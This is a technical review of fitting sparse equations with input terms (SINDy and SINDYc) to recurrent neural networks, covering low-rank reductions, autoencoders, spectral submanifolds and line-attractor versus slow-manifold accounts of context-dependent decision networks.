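This equation has a linear leak that the real unit does not have near zero. It predicts that a state of 0.1 loses about three quarters of its value in ten time units, while the real unit loses 3%. The fit is reasonable on average but poor near zero, where the unit integrates. One precaution is to repeat the fit over narrower ranges and see whether the linear term shrinks.

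Thresholding also shifts the remaining coefficients. A threshold of 0.1 would delete −0.042u³, and the refit would partly compensate by changing the coefficient of u, from 0.5 to 0.475 if u is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and varies independently of x. Adding tanh(x + 0.5u) to the library would avoid all of these errors, but the analyst would need to know the weight 0.5 beforehand.

### When the input is only ever 0 or 1

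Many inputs to task networks are cues that are either off or on. If u is always 0 or 1, then u, u² and u³ are the same column of numbers, and so are xu and xu². The data from the unit above then fix only the sums of their coefficients:

dx/dt ≈ −0.333x³ + 0.458u − 0.25xu − 0.5x²u

The coefficient 0.458 is 0.5 − 0.042, and the regression could equally have assigned it to u² or u³. The resulting equations give the same values on every recorded input but differ on others. The table shows how strongly each one pushes a state at x = 0.

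| Input u | Exact, tanh(0.5u) | 0.458u | 0.458u² | 0.458u³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 3.67 |

Identical columns can also cause thresholding to remove a strong input. When many solutions fit equally well, least-squares software commonly returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Here, that solution splits 0.458 equally among u, u² and u³, giving each a coefficient of 0.153. A threshold of 0.2 would delete all three, and the fitted unit would no longer respond to its input at x = 0.

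The duplicates do no harm if the analyst keeps only one column from each identical set and claims no more than the data support. The difference between cue on and cue off, F(x, 1) − F(x, 0), is still well determined, and for this unit it is about 0.458 − 0.25x − 0.5x². The analyst cannot tell from these data how the effect would grow if the cue were stronger, because separating a constant, u, u² and u³ takes at least four different input values.

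Paired cues cause a related problem. The decision-making network that Marraffa and colleagues studied has two context inputs, and in every trial one is 1 and the other is 0. Their sum is always 1, which duplicates the constant column, so the analyst has to drop either the constant or one of the context inputs. The analyst can instead feed the network intermediate values, as Marraffa and colleagues did when they moved gradually from one context to the other. But the network never received such values in training, so its response to them may have little to do with how it performs the task.

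### What is easier and what is harder than in a physical system

Several of the usual difficulties of equation discovery don't arise with an artificial network. Its states have no measurement noise, and the analyst can usually switch off any noise added for training, as Marraffa and colleagues did before fitting their models.

The rates of change can be exact as well. Programs usually simulate a continuous-time RNN in steps of length Δt, adding Δt·f(x, u) to the state at each step. Therefore, (x(t+1) − x(t))/Δt equals f(x, u) up to rounding error.

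The analyst can also choose any state and input, so one step from each combination is enough. For the one-unit example, combining 21 states with 21 inputs gives 441 data points in which state and input are completely unrelated.

The main difficulty is size. With 100 units and 2 inputs, the library already has

C(104, 2) = 5,356

terms at degree 2, and it has 187,460 at degree 3. There is one equation for each unit, so the degree-2 fit alone involves 535,600 coefficients.

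There is also no reason to expect a sparse answer for single units. If a unit applies tanh to a weighted sum of all 100 activities and both inputs, its expansion contains 182,104 different cubic products, and each has a nonzero coefficient unless one of the weights is zero. Another common form of network applies tanh to each activity before the weights, dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu. Up to degree 3, its expansion has only 202 terms per unit, which are every x_j, every x_j³ and the two inputs. But 202 terms for each of 100 units would still not make a readable explanation.

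If the recorded activity stays close to a plane inside the 100-dimensional space, two numbers nearly determine all 100 state columns, so many different equations fit equally well. Choosing states at random would avoid this, but the network never reaches most of those states during the task.

The usual approach is to replace the hidden state with a few reduced variables and fit an equation to those. The choice of variables affects how sparse the equation can be. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) works through a textbook example with an oscillation, in which a change of coordinates removes every quadratic term and reduces the equations from 11 terms to 8. In the new form, one can see directly that a stable cycle appears when a parameter passes zero. For a network with inputs, the choice of variables also affects which changes appear in the equation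 as effects of the input.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most. The analyst keeps the first few directions as the columns of a matrix P and projects the state onto them, η = Pᵀ(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average state. If the network has the form dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu, the input enters the reduced equation as an added term, PᵀBu. The other terms still depend on the full state x, so the analyst has to assume that η determines them.

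PCA ranks directions by their variance, and a direction with little variance can still have a large effect. Here is an invented pair of equations:

dx₁/dt = 10x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.1u

Suppose u stays between −1 and 1. Then x₂ never exceeds 0.1 in size, while x₁ can range over several units, so PCA would keep x₁ and discard x₂. If the input changes slowly, x₂ is close to 0.1u and the reduced equation dx₁/dt = u works well. But if an input of 1 stops after being on for a long time, the remaining activity in x₂ takes about one time unit to decay, while x₁ rises by another 1. An equation with only x₁ and u cannot reproduce this rise as an effect of the input, because the input is already zero. In the regression, the rise ends up as error or, if functions of x₁ happen to match it, as autonomous dynamics.

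The state varies strongly in some directions because an input pushes it, and in others because the network's own connections move it. PCA also often blends these two sources of variance in a single component. One can still fit an equation to such components, but it is harder to say what each variable represents.

### Low-rank networks

Low-rank networks offer a more principled set of variables. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent patterns from which one can build it. In a rank-one network, every recurrent weight is a product of two numbers,

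W_ij = m_i n_j / N

where N is the number of units. All units contribute to one shared signal, with strengths n_j, and each receives that signal with strength m_i. With one input, whose weights are I_i, the network follows

τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + m_i (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j) + I_i u

The state can then move only along the direction m or the direction I, once any other activity present at the start has died away. One can therefore write x_i = m_i κ + I_i v, with just two numbers, κ and v. Substituting this gives

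τ dv/dt = −v + u

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(m_j κ + I_j v)

The variable v is a smoothed copy of the input u that lags it by about τ. All the recurrent computation is in κ. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) show that, in general, a rank-R network without input reduces exactly to R equations. They point out that with inputs, the state still stays in the subspace defined by the recurrent and input weights, even if the inputs change over time.

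If every unit has m = n = 1 and I = 0.5, the second equation becomes τ dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(κ + 0.5v). This is the one-unit example again, with v in place of u, so its expansion describes a network of any size whose units all have these weights. When the weights differ between units, the coefficients become averages. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over all units, the expansion is

τ dκ/dt ≈ (⟨nm⟩ − 1)κ + ⟨nI⟩v − ⟨nm³⟩κ³/3 − ⟨nm²I⟩κ²v − ⟨nmI²⟩κv² − ⟨nI³⟩v³/3

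The network holds its value near zero if ⟨nm⟩ = 1. Products of κ and v appear even though each unit in the full network only adds its input.

The derivation also shows which input to put in a SINDYc library. The equation for κ contains v, so a model fitted with only κ and the raw input u in the library would be wrong for about τ after every change in the input. The analyst can avoid this by smoothing the recorded input to obtain v and using v in place of u.

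Networks trained without restrictions generally have full rank, so this reduction does not apply to them directly. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) introduced a method for such networks called LINT (low-rank inference from neural trajectories). LINT trains a low-rank network to reproduce the activity of each unit in another network when both receive the same inputs. It adjusts m, n and I to minimize the squared difference between the two networks' activities.

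Valente and colleagues first applied LINT to 512-unit networks that were low-rank, so that they knew the right answer. Across four tasks, it explained 91% to 98% of the variance in activity. The recovered weights had correlations of only 0.39 to 0.57 with the true ones, because many different weights produce nearly the same activity. After Valente and colleagues removed the part of n that should not matter according to their theory, the correlations rose to between 0.93 and 0.99 on three tasks. On the fourth, which requires comparing two stimuli separated by a delay, the correlation reached only 0.63.

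Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to full-rank networks. In a context-dependent decision task, the network receives two noisy signals and two on-off cues, and must report the average sign of the signal that the active cue selects. A rank-one network reproduced the trained network's activity accurately, and higher ranks helped only slightly. The rank-one network also performed the task when they connected it to the original output weights, although they had not trained it on the output. Rank two was enough for the delayed comparison task.

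These low-rank networks are not visible in the original weights. The standard way to simplify a weight matrix is to keep only its largest components (a truncated singular value decomposition). On the decision task, this needed rank 4 or 5 to approximate the original network, and a much higher rank for some training settings. LINT can presumably use a lower rank because it only has to match the activity that occurs in the task, while truncation approximates the whole matrix.

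Valente and colleagues also used the decision network to test the mechanism. They grouped the units of the rank-one network by their weights and found two populations with strong weights from the context cues. A cue moves the units of a population to a steeper or flatter part of the tanh, which changes how strongly they pass on the signals. Silencing one population in the rank-one network impaired performance in only one context, and silencing the other impaired performance only in the other context. Every unit has a counterpart in the original network, so they silenced the same units there and found the same pattern of errors. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because LINT was not fitted to the original network with units silenced.

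In the expansion above, this kind of gating appears as a product of c² and v. A weak cue c with weights C_i adds terms including −⟨nIC²⟩c²v. Depending on the weights, this term can strengthen, weaken or cancel the direct effect of the signal, ⟨nI⟩v.

LINT mainly loses whatever the original network does outside the fitted directions, and anything it would do under inputs not in the data. Valente and colleagues caution that their two main tasks are particularly easy to solve with few dimensions. They therefore tried a task in which the network must output the K-th last of a series of stimuli, and the required rank grew roughly in proportion to K. They did not test networks with gated units, such as LSTMs.

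LINT doesn't produce a short equation, either. The rate of change of κ is still an average of hundreds of tanh functions, and approximating it with a few polynomial terms would take a further regression on κ and v. If the network is piecewise linear (its activation function is made of straight segments, as in ReLU units), one can find the fixed points without that regression. Pals and colleagues prove that for a fixed rank the search grows only polynomially with the number of units. With 100 units, rank two and one bend per unit, it requires solving at most 5,051 pairs of linear equations, compared with about 10³⁰ systems in a naive search. A constant input only shifts the position of each bend, so the same search should work for any such input.

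### Autoencoders with SINDYc inside

With both PCA and low-rank networks, the variables are fixed before the sparse regression. An autoencoder can learn the variables and the equation together. Its encoder compresses the data to a few numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the data from them. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues, 2025) puts a SINDYc equation between the encoder and decoder. One encoder compresses the state to z and another compresses the input to w. The equation predicts the next z from the current z and w, and a decoder converts the prediction back to a full state.

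Training minimizes the sum of the error in the predicted next state, the errors in reconstructing the current state and input, and a LASSO penalty on the equation's coefficients.

Wolf and colleagues tested it on simulated fluids, not on RNNs. For the Burgers equation, a simplified one-dimensional fluid model with eight controls, they allowed two state variables and two input variables. When the model observed 48 points of the fluid, its first equation was

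z₁(t+1) = −0.688z₁z₂ + 0.497z₁³ − 0.195z₁²z₂ + 0.288w₁

With all 256 points observed, the same procedure gave

z₁(t+1) = 0.795z₁² + 0.420z₁z₂ − 0.676z₁³ + 0.224z₁²z₂ + 0.159w₂

The two equations look quite different although the fluid is the same. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to differences in training and data, and to such representations not being unique. An analyst therefore cannot interpret the individual terms without examining the encoder. In both cases, the model used only one of the two input variables, which suggests that one number was enough to summarize the eight controls.

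The equations are also less sparse than they look. Wolf and colleagues left out terms with coefficients below 0.15 to make the equations readable, but training did not set those coefficients to zero. In the four Burgers models, 36% to 55% of the coefficients were above this cut-off.

None of the printed equations contains a state-input product, apparently because the libraries had none for the regression to choose. The libraries for the different models contained 11, 20 and 85 functions, which is exactly the number of state polynomials up to degree 3 plus one linear term for each input variable. The absence of these products is therefore probably not a finding about fluids.

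A flexible encoder can also hide such products of input and state. For example, when x is positive, substituting z = ln x turns dx/dt = −x + ux into dz/dt = −1 + u, where the input is purely additive. Whether an input adds to or multiplies the state therefore depends on the coordinates, and an autoencoder trained to produce equations with few terms may well learn coordinates in which a product disappears.

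The number of reduced variables matters too. For the Navier–Stokes equations, a more realistic fluid model with 882 recorded values, Wolf and colleagues got good results with six state variables and two input variables. With three state variables and one input variable, the error on new data was about ten times as large, and a controller trained on the model performed badly.

To explain an RNN, the analyst should train the encoder and the equation but keep the network's own weights fixed. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* instead gradually trains a recurrent network so that its hidden state follows a sparse equation. This is reasonable for modeling the physical system behind the network's sensor readings, but it changes the network that someone else might want to explain. The paper warns that applying SINDy to the hidden state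 before this training is unlikely to give a good fit. Part of the reason may be that its library has no input term, although the network receives sensor readings, so the warning doesn't necessarily apply to SINDYc.

### Spectral submanifolds

Marraffa and colleagues choose their variables from the network's dynamics near a fixed point. They hold the input constant, find a fixed point x₀ and linearize the dynamics around it. This gives a set of directions, each with its own rate of growth or decay. If some directions decay much faster than the others, the state soon depends almost entirely on the slow ones. With decay rates of 0.1 and 5, for example, the slow part has 90% of its original size after one time unit, while the fast part has 0.7%.

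The slow directions of a linear system form a flat line or plane, and the corresponding surface in a nonlinear system is curved. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest surface that is tangent to the slow directions at the fixed point and that trajectories never leave once on it. It exists if the rates meet certain conditions, roughly that no fast rate equals a whole-number combination of slow ones. Unlike the linear approximation, the surface can extend far enough to include several fixed points or a cycle.

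A program called SSMLearn estimates the surface from simulated trajectories. With V as the matrix of slow directions, the reduced variables are η = Vᵀ(x − x₀). SSMLearn fits two polynomials, one for the shape of the surface and one for the motion on it:

x ≈ x₀ + Vη + H·(products of η of degree 2 and higher)

dη/dt ≈ W_r·(products of η of degree 1 and higher)

H and W_r are tables of fitted coefficients. The second line has the form of a SINDy regression without the step that keeps only a few terms, so Marraffa and colleagues' models of networks trained on decision, oscillation and memory tasks are dense.

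Marraffa and colleagues include the input, a constant parameter, in the equation by treating it as an additional state variable μ whose rate of change is zero. They fit a polynomial in η and μ that can contain products of the two, as in SINDYc.

This method does not capture the fast changes that occur before the state reaches the surface. It also needs a fixed point that persists as the input varies. In the decision-making network, the relevant fixed point disappeared when the stimulus changed sign, and no single polynomial could cover the whole range of stimuli. Inputs that vary within a trial are also a problem. Marraffa and colleagues handle noise by extending the theory to weak, bounded disturbances, but a stimulus that can move a network from one memory to another may be too strong for that extension to apply.

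### When the reduced variables depend on the input

Fitting a separate model for each constant input has a less obvious consequence. The fixed point x₀ usually moves when the input changes, and so do the slow directions. The reduced variables then depend on the input as well as the state, η = φ(x, u). By the chain rule,

dη/dt = (∂φ/∂x) f(x, u) + (∂φ/∂u) du/dt

The second term has nothing to do with how the network responds to its input. It arises because the coordinates themselves move.

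A simple case is dx/dt = −x + u, which has its fixed point at x = u. Measuring the state from that point gives η = x − u, and the equation becomes

dη/dt = −η − du/dt

While the input is constant, the last term is zero and the data satisfy dη/dt = −η. A regression on such data would find no input term, although the input completely determines where the state settles. If u jumps from 0 to 1, η immediately drops by 1, even though x has not yet moved. A library without du/dt cannot represent this drop, and the regression may spread the error over other terms, including the autonomous ones.

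In discrete time, the corresponding problem is that η(t+1) depends on u(t+1), the next input. Adding a column for the change in the input, u(t+1) − u(t), would solve it in this example. With a nonlinear φ, the analyst would also need products of that change with other variables.

Defining the reduced variables from the state alone is simpler. A fixed PCA projection does this, as do the separate encoders of Wolf and colleagues. In a low-rank network, the state determines both κ and v if the directions m and I differ. An encoder that took both x and u would bring back the extra term.

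The joint polynomial of Marraffa and colleagues uses one projection for all values of μ, so it also avoids moving coordinates, but the surface can still move. Suppose a fast variable y follows dy/dt = −5(y − x² − u), where x changes slowly. The state settles close to the surface y = x² + u, and a jump in u from 0 to 1 raises this surface by 1. The state needs about 0.9 time units to close 99% of the gap, and until then an equation for motion on the surface can be wrong even if its coefficients are correct.

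## Accumulating evidence: decision models and a context-dependent network

Many decisions between two options work like a running total, which noisy evidence moves towards one option or the other until it has moved far enough to trigger a choice. Because the evidence is an input, these decisions are a natural first case for an equation with a separate input term. The two closest studies each cover part of this case. One applied SINDy to simulated decision models without including an input in the library, and the other fitted dense polynomials to a trained network.

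### Sparse fits to four simulated models

Lenfesty, Bhattacharyya and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Uncovering dynamical equations of stochastic decision models using data-driven SINDy algorithm*, simulated four models that psychologists and neuroscientists use to describe decisions. The simplest is the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision variable X follows

dX/dt = A + noise

The drift A stands for the strength of the evidence. It ranged from 0 to 0.04, and the noise size σ was 0.11. Each trial started at X = 0 and ended when X reached 1 (a correct choice) or −1 (an error).

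The leaky competing accumulator (LCA) has one unit per option. Each unit decays at rate k and inhibits the other with strength b:

dy₁/dt = −ky₁ − by₂ + S₁ + noise

dy₂/dt = −ky₂ − by₁ + S₂ + noise

The unit that reaches its threshold first determines the choice. The equations are easier to understand in terms of the difference D = y₁ − y₂ and the sum M = y₁ + y₂. Leaving out the noise, they become

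dD/dt = (b − k)D + S₁ − S₂

dM/dt = −(b + k)M + S₁ + S₂

One version of the LCA has b = k = 10, so its difference D is an exact running total of S₁ − S₂, much like X in the drift-diffusion model. The other version has k = 3 and b = 4, so a small lead in D grows exponentially at rate 1.

The fourth model is a nonlinear switch, dX/dt = εX + X³ − X⁵ + b₀ + noise, where b₀ is the evidence and ε = 0.05.

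Lenfesty and colleagues ran 10,000 trials at each evidence level and fitted each level separately, using a library containing only polynomials in the decision variables. They compared fitting a single trial, fitting many single trials and averaging the coefficients, and fitting all trials together. SINDy does not estimate the noise, so they gave each fitted model the same random numbers as the original model. This isolates errors in the equation, but makes the simulated time courses look more alike than they would with independent noise.

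The listed coefficients are for the strongest evidence. Pairs of numbers refer to the two units, and all decay and inhibition values appear as positive numbers.

| Quantity | True value | Single trial | Averaged | All trials together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion: A | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Runaway LCA: decay | 3, 3 | 1.99, 1.19 | 3.01, 2.92 | 2.89, 2.3 |
| Runaway LCA: inhibition | 4, 4 | 2.64, 3.15 | 4.10, 4.07 | 3.79, 3.78 |
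| Runaway LCA: inputs | 3.05, 1.85 | 2.6, 1.3 | 3.09, 1.9 | 3.0, 1.75 |
| Balanced LCA: decay | 10, 10 | 1.51, 0.95 | 1.12, 1.11 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Balanced LCA: inhibition | 10, 10 | 1.46, 1.0 | 1.14, 1.18 | 0.9, 0.92 |
| Balanced LCA: inputs | 3.04, 3 | 0.51, 0.3 | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.28, 0.27 |

For weaker evidence, the main results are the predicted choices and decision times. With single-trial fits, the predictions of accuracy became worse as the evidence grew from zero in every model except the runaway LCA. Stronger evidence ends trials sooner, which leaves less data to fit. The drift-diffusion predictions improved again at the strongest evidence levels. The runaway LCA gave the best single-trial predictions, and they improved with stronger evidence because its growing lead soon outweighs the noise.

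Fitting all trials together greatly improved the choice predictions for the drift-diffusion model, but it didn't improve on averaging for the runaway LCA. It helped overall for the nonlinear switch, although the predicted accuracies were still off when the evidence was strong.

### Why averaging the coefficients overestimates the drift

In the drift-diffusion row, if the library contains only a constant, least squares returns roughly the average rate of change, which is the net change in X divided by the length of the trial. A trial that ends at the correct threshold after time T therefore gives an estimate of roughly 1/T.

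A single such estimate is very noisy. With A = 0.04, trials last 25 time units on average, and the standard error is about 0.022, more than half the drift. With A = 0.01, the standard error is about 0.013, larger than the drift.

Averaging these estimates adds a bias, because short trials give large values of 1/T and every trial counts equally. If we ignore the roughly one trial in 700 that ends at the wrong threshold, the average of 1/T for a threshold at distance 1 is A + σ² = 0.04 + 0.012 = 0.052, which is the value in the table. A joint fit removes nearly all of this bias because it in effect divides the total distance by the total time. The same bias would affect an RNN study that cut each trial off at the moment of decision and then averaged the coefficients.

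Averaging the activity instead of the coefficients causes a different problem. Trials drop out as they reach a threshold, so the average of the remaining trials levels off below it. Lenfesty and colleagues warn that this plateau can look like a stable fixed point even if the model is a perfect integrator, so they avoided averaging the activity.

### Good predictions from the wrong equation

For the balanced LCA, the fitted coefficients are about a tenth of the true ones, but their ratios are nearly right. The true sum M settles at (3.04 + 3)/20 = 0.30, and in the joint fit it settles at about 0.31. The fit therefore recovers the line along which the two units compete, but the fitted state approaches this line at a rate of 1.8 instead of 20.

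The smoothing may be responsible. Lenfesty and colleagues applied a filter that estimates each rate of change from samples on both sides of a moment. Once M only fluctuates around a fixed average, it is as likely to be rising as falling at any given value. A two-sided derivative is then uncorrelated with M, so the regression estimates almost no decay. This effect should be weaker in the runaway LCA, because its trials are shorter and the initial approach to the line takes up more of the data. Using differences from each step to the next, which are exact for most RNNs, avoids the problem.

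A small mismatch between inhibition (b) and decay (k) affects the decision more than the overall scale does. Integration requires b = k, but in the joint fit inhibition exceeds decay by 0.03 for one unit and 0.05 for the other, so the difference D grows by itself at a rate of about 0.04. Lenfesty and colleagues report a similar problem in the averaged fits, with decisions coming much too early when the evidence was weak.

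They chose the polynomial order by how well the fitted model reproduced choices and decision times. For the balanced LCA, the best order was zero, meaning that each unit changes at a constant rate. That equation behaves like the drift-diffusion model, which the balanced LCA approximates, so its success is unsurprising. But it contains neither decay nor inhibition, both of which were strong in the simulated units.

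The nonlinear switch is another case where good predictions do not mean correct terms. The averaged fit at the strongest evidence was

dX/dt = 0.009 + 0.072X − 0.279X² + 2.180X³ − 2.037X⁴ + 0.231X⁵

This equation uses every function in the library, so it is not sparse. The true equation is 0.008 + 0.05X + X³ − X⁵. (The supplement gives the cubic coefficient as −1, but the fit agrees with the +1 in the main text.) At X = 0.5, the fitted equation gives a rate of change of 0.128 and the true one gives 0.127. At X = −0.5, they give −0.50 and −0.11. With strong positive evidence, few trials go far below zero, so the data hardly constrain the equation there. Fitting weak and strong evidence of both signs together would have provided data on both sides of zero.

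### Constant evidence looks like a bias

In each of these fits, the evidence stayed constant and the library had no column for it. The equation could therefore represent the evidence only in its constant term, where it cannot be distinguished from a bias, a tendency to drift towards one option regardless of the evidence.

Suppose the true equation is dx/dt = αu + β, where u is the evidence and β the bias. If the drift is 0.2 when u = 0.1 and 0.5 when u = 0.4, then

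α = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.4 − 0.1) = 1

β = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1

If all the data are at u = 0.1, a drift of 0.2 could mean α = 2 with no bias, α = 1 with a bias of 0.1, or α = 0 (no effect of the evidence) with a bias of 0.2. At u = 0.4, these three versions predict drifts of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. More trials at u = 0.1 would measure the drift more precisely but would not separate the effect of the evidence from the bias.

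Constant evidence, like a constant context cue, can be mistaken for part of the network's own dynamics. If dx/dt = u + 0.5ux and u is always 0.4, the data satisfy dx/dt = 0.4 + 0.2x, where the 0.2x term looks like an instability built into the network.

Lenfesty and colleagues simulated enough evidence levels to avoid this. Combining the levels in one regression and adding a column for u would turn their procedure into SINDYc, and three or more levels would also show whether the drift rises linearly with u. Within each version of the LCA, however, S₁ varied across levels but S₂ did not, so even a combined regression could not separate the effect of S₂ from a constant bias.

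Evidence that fluctuates within a trial is better still, provided the analyst has a record of it. In the drift-diffusion model, the noise is unobserved and makes A harder to estimate. But if an experimenter feeds noisy evidence to an RNN, the fluctuations are part of the known input u, so they help determine the coefficient of u.

### A network that integrates one of two signals

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to look at a cloud of colored, moving dots and report either the direction of motion or the most common color. A cue indicated which to report, so the same dots could have opposite correct answers. Recordings from a frontal region involved in choosing eye movements showed no evidence that the irrelevant signal was filtered out before reaching that region.

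They then trained an RNN on a similar task. Its output was close to a running total of the relevant signal, with an upper and a lower limit, and the irrelevant signal had no effect on it.

Marraffa and colleagues analyzed a 100-unit network trained on this task:

τ dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu

The input u contains the two context cues and two sensory signals, s₁ (relevant in context 1) and s₂ (relevant in context 2). The signals took the values ±0.009, ±0.036 and ±0.15 in training. Each trial starts with only a context cue on. The signals then switch on, and the output must approach 1 or −1.

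### The line-attractor account

Mante and colleagues explained their network with two features, an approximate line attractor and what they call a selection vector. Position along the line represents the evidence accumulated so far. The selection vector determines how far a given input eventually moves the state along the line.

An invented system with two variables shows how this works:

dx/dt = gy

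dy/dt = −y

Here x is the position along the line and y is activity off the line. Without input, y decays to zero and x then stays where it is. If a brief pulse adds a to x and b to y, x changes by another gb as y decays. The total change in x is a + gb, which is the dot product of the pulse (a, b) and the selection vector (1, g).

Suppose the context cue sets g to 1 when a signal is relevant and to 0 when it is irrelevant. A pulse with a = 0 and b = 1 enters the network identically in both contexts, but it changes the total by 1 when the signal is relevant and leaves it unchanged otherwise. This is how Mante and colleagues' circuit could both select and integrate signals without a filter in front of it.

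*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation for a larger network. It uses the linear approximation dr/dt = Mr around a point on the line. One eigenvalue of M is zero, which corresponds to movement along the line. The others have negative real parts, so activity in those directions decays. If the columns of V are the eigenvectors of M, the selection vector s is the row of V⁻¹ that belongs to the zero eigenvalue. A pulse i moves the state along the line by s · i.

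### The slow-manifold account

Marraffa and colleagues replace the line attractor with a curve on which the network moves slowly but generally does not stay still. With the sensory signals off, they found a stable fixed point near the origin, and states that began within 0.5 of the origin moved slowly towards that point. They argue that the "slow points" of the earlier account lie on the curve. They also found two other stable fixed points, one for each choice, at every input value they examined.

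With a clear relevant signal on, an unstable fixed point separates the two choices. Using their spectral submanifold method, they fitted one equation to the motion on the curve,

dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

where η is the distance from the unstable fixed point along its unstable direction. The simulated activity lay within about 0.007 of the fitted curve on average, and rollouts of the full reduced model had an error of about 0.03. This dense fit reduces 100 variables to one with little loss, at least when the input is constant.

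The equation has no input or constant term. The evidence changes the coefficients and the location of η = 0, but one fitted equation isn't enough to show that the evidence determines them. Marraffa and colleagues compare fits and fixed points at different inputs and conclude that the relevant signal moves the boundary between the two choices. The network starts near the origin and ends at the choice on the same side of the boundary as its starting state.

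They also fitted polynomials in η and one changing input, up to total order nine, with up to 55 terms. When they gradually changed from one context to the other while the two signals conflicted, states near zero switched to the other choice halfway through. Varying the irrelevant signal between −0.036 and 0.036 barely changed the equation for η. Both results agree with what the task requires.

The relevant signal was harder to include. In context 2, the network goes through four saddle-node bifurcations as s₂ varies between about −0.015 and 0.020, a range that includes the weakest signals used in training. In each bifurcation, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together or merge and vanish. One unstable fixed point separates the choices for negative signals and another separates them for positive signals, so no single polynomial measured from either point covered the whole range.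 Describing the input as moving a single boundary is therefore a simplification.

A polynomial in fixed coordinates could cover the whole range. Consider this invented equation, which has the form of the nonlinear switch above but with a negative ε:

dx/dt = −0.05x + x³ − x⁵ + u

With u = 0, the equation has stable fixed points at 0 and ±0.97 and unstable ones at ±0.23. Once u exceeds 0.0043, the middle stable point merges with the unstable one above it, leaving only the unstable point below zero, and a state that starts at 0 moves to the positive choice. Negative evidence has the opposite effect and leaves the unstable point above zero. Four terms are therefore enough to describe the response to positive, negative and absent evidence, although the equation has two saddle-node bifurcations and the network has four.

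This suggests that a one-variable SINDYc fit to the decision network would need a polynomial of order five or higher, because the network has at least five fixed points for some inputs. The choice of threshold also matters, because a threshold of 0.1 would delete the −0.05x term. The fixed point at 0 would then be unstable, and the state would no longer stay near 0 until evidence arrives.

### When the input pushes the wrong way

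Marraffa and colleagues' main evidence against the older account is that the input can push towards the wrong choice. At s₂ = 0.036, the input vector's projection onto the slow curve points towards the negative choice, but the network correctly settles on the positive one.

In an equation with only one variable, a push and a moved boundary are the same thing. For dx/dt = x − x³ + u with u = 0.1, the input pushes x upwards and also moves the unstable fixed point down from 0 to about −0.1. A state that starts at 0 ends at the positive choice, whichever way one describes it. The two descriptions can disagree only if the input also acts through other variables, as in this invented system:

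dx/dt = x − x³ + y − 0.5u

dy/dt = −10y + 10u

The direct push on x is −0.5u, and looking only at this term would lead to predicting the wrong choice. But y quickly approaches u, and from then on x changes at the rate x − x³ + 0.5u. With u = 0.2 and both variables starting at zero, x dips to about −0.003, then rises and settles near 1.05.

The slow-manifold account gets this right, since the boundary is at −0.1 and the state starts above it. The line-attractor account also gets it right if one uses the selection vector. Without the x − x³ term, x holds its value and the selection vector is (1, 0.1). Its dot product with the input vector (−0.5, 10) is positive (0.5).

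How one measures the push therefore matters. Marraffa and colleagues obtain their reduced variable by perpendicular projection, which would give −0.5 in this example. The selection vector also includes what the input contributes later through the other directions. If Marraffa and colleagues projected the input vector in the same way as the state, their result rules out the idea that the direct push determines the outcome, but it doesn't count against the account of Mante and colleagues.

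Other experiments would separate the two accounts better. For example, if the invented system started at x = −0.15 with the same evidence, u = 0.2, its state would be below the boundary and would end at the negative choice, however long the positive evidence lasted. On a true line attractor, the same evidence would bring the total above zero within about two time units. One could run the same test on the trained network.

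Near an unstable fixed point, the effect of a pulse also depends on its timing. With a growth rate of 1, a pulse that comes one time unit earlier has about 2.7 times the effect on the final state, whereas on a line attractor early and late pulses have the same effect. If the evidence stops early, a line attractor holds the total, while the network of Marraffa and colleagues should slowly lose a small total. A trial may be too short to show this loss, in which case both accounts describe the network adequately and the line attractor is simpler.

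*Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* (2020) describes a network trained to reproduce both the choices and the neural recordings of a monkey. The network had a grid of fixed points for different stimulus conditions instead of a one-dimensional line attractor.

### Three ways for context to act

Pagan and colleagues list three ways in which a pulse can move the total further when it is relevant. They start from the difference between the contexts, s_rel · i_rel − s_irr · i_irr, and rewrite it as

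s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī

A bar means the average over the two contexts, and Δ means the difference between them. The symbols ∥ and ⊥ mark the parts of Δi along the line attractor and perpendicular to it. Like the split between autonomous dynamics and input, this is an identity, so it applies to every network whose line attractor points the same way in both contexts.

- Direct input modulation, s̄ · Δi∥: context changes how strongly a pulse pushes along the line.
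- Indirect input modulation, s̄ · Δi⊥: context changes the push in other directions, which reaches the line later.
- Selection vector modulation, Δs · ī: context changes the recurrent dynamics that carry the pulse onto the line.

As an invented example, let s be (1, 1) and i be (0.2, 0.8) when the signal is relevant, and let s be (1, 0) and i be (0, 0.5) when it is not. The pulse moves the total by 1 in the first context and by 0 in the second. Direct input modulation accounts for 0.2 of the difference, indirect input modulation for 0.15 and selection vector modulation for 0.65.

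In a SINDYc equation, the three mechanisms would appear as different terms. Let c be 1 when the signal u is relevant and 0 otherwise, and write

dx/dt = (a₀ + a₁c)u + (g₀ + g₁c)y

dy/dt = −y + (p₀ + p₁c)u

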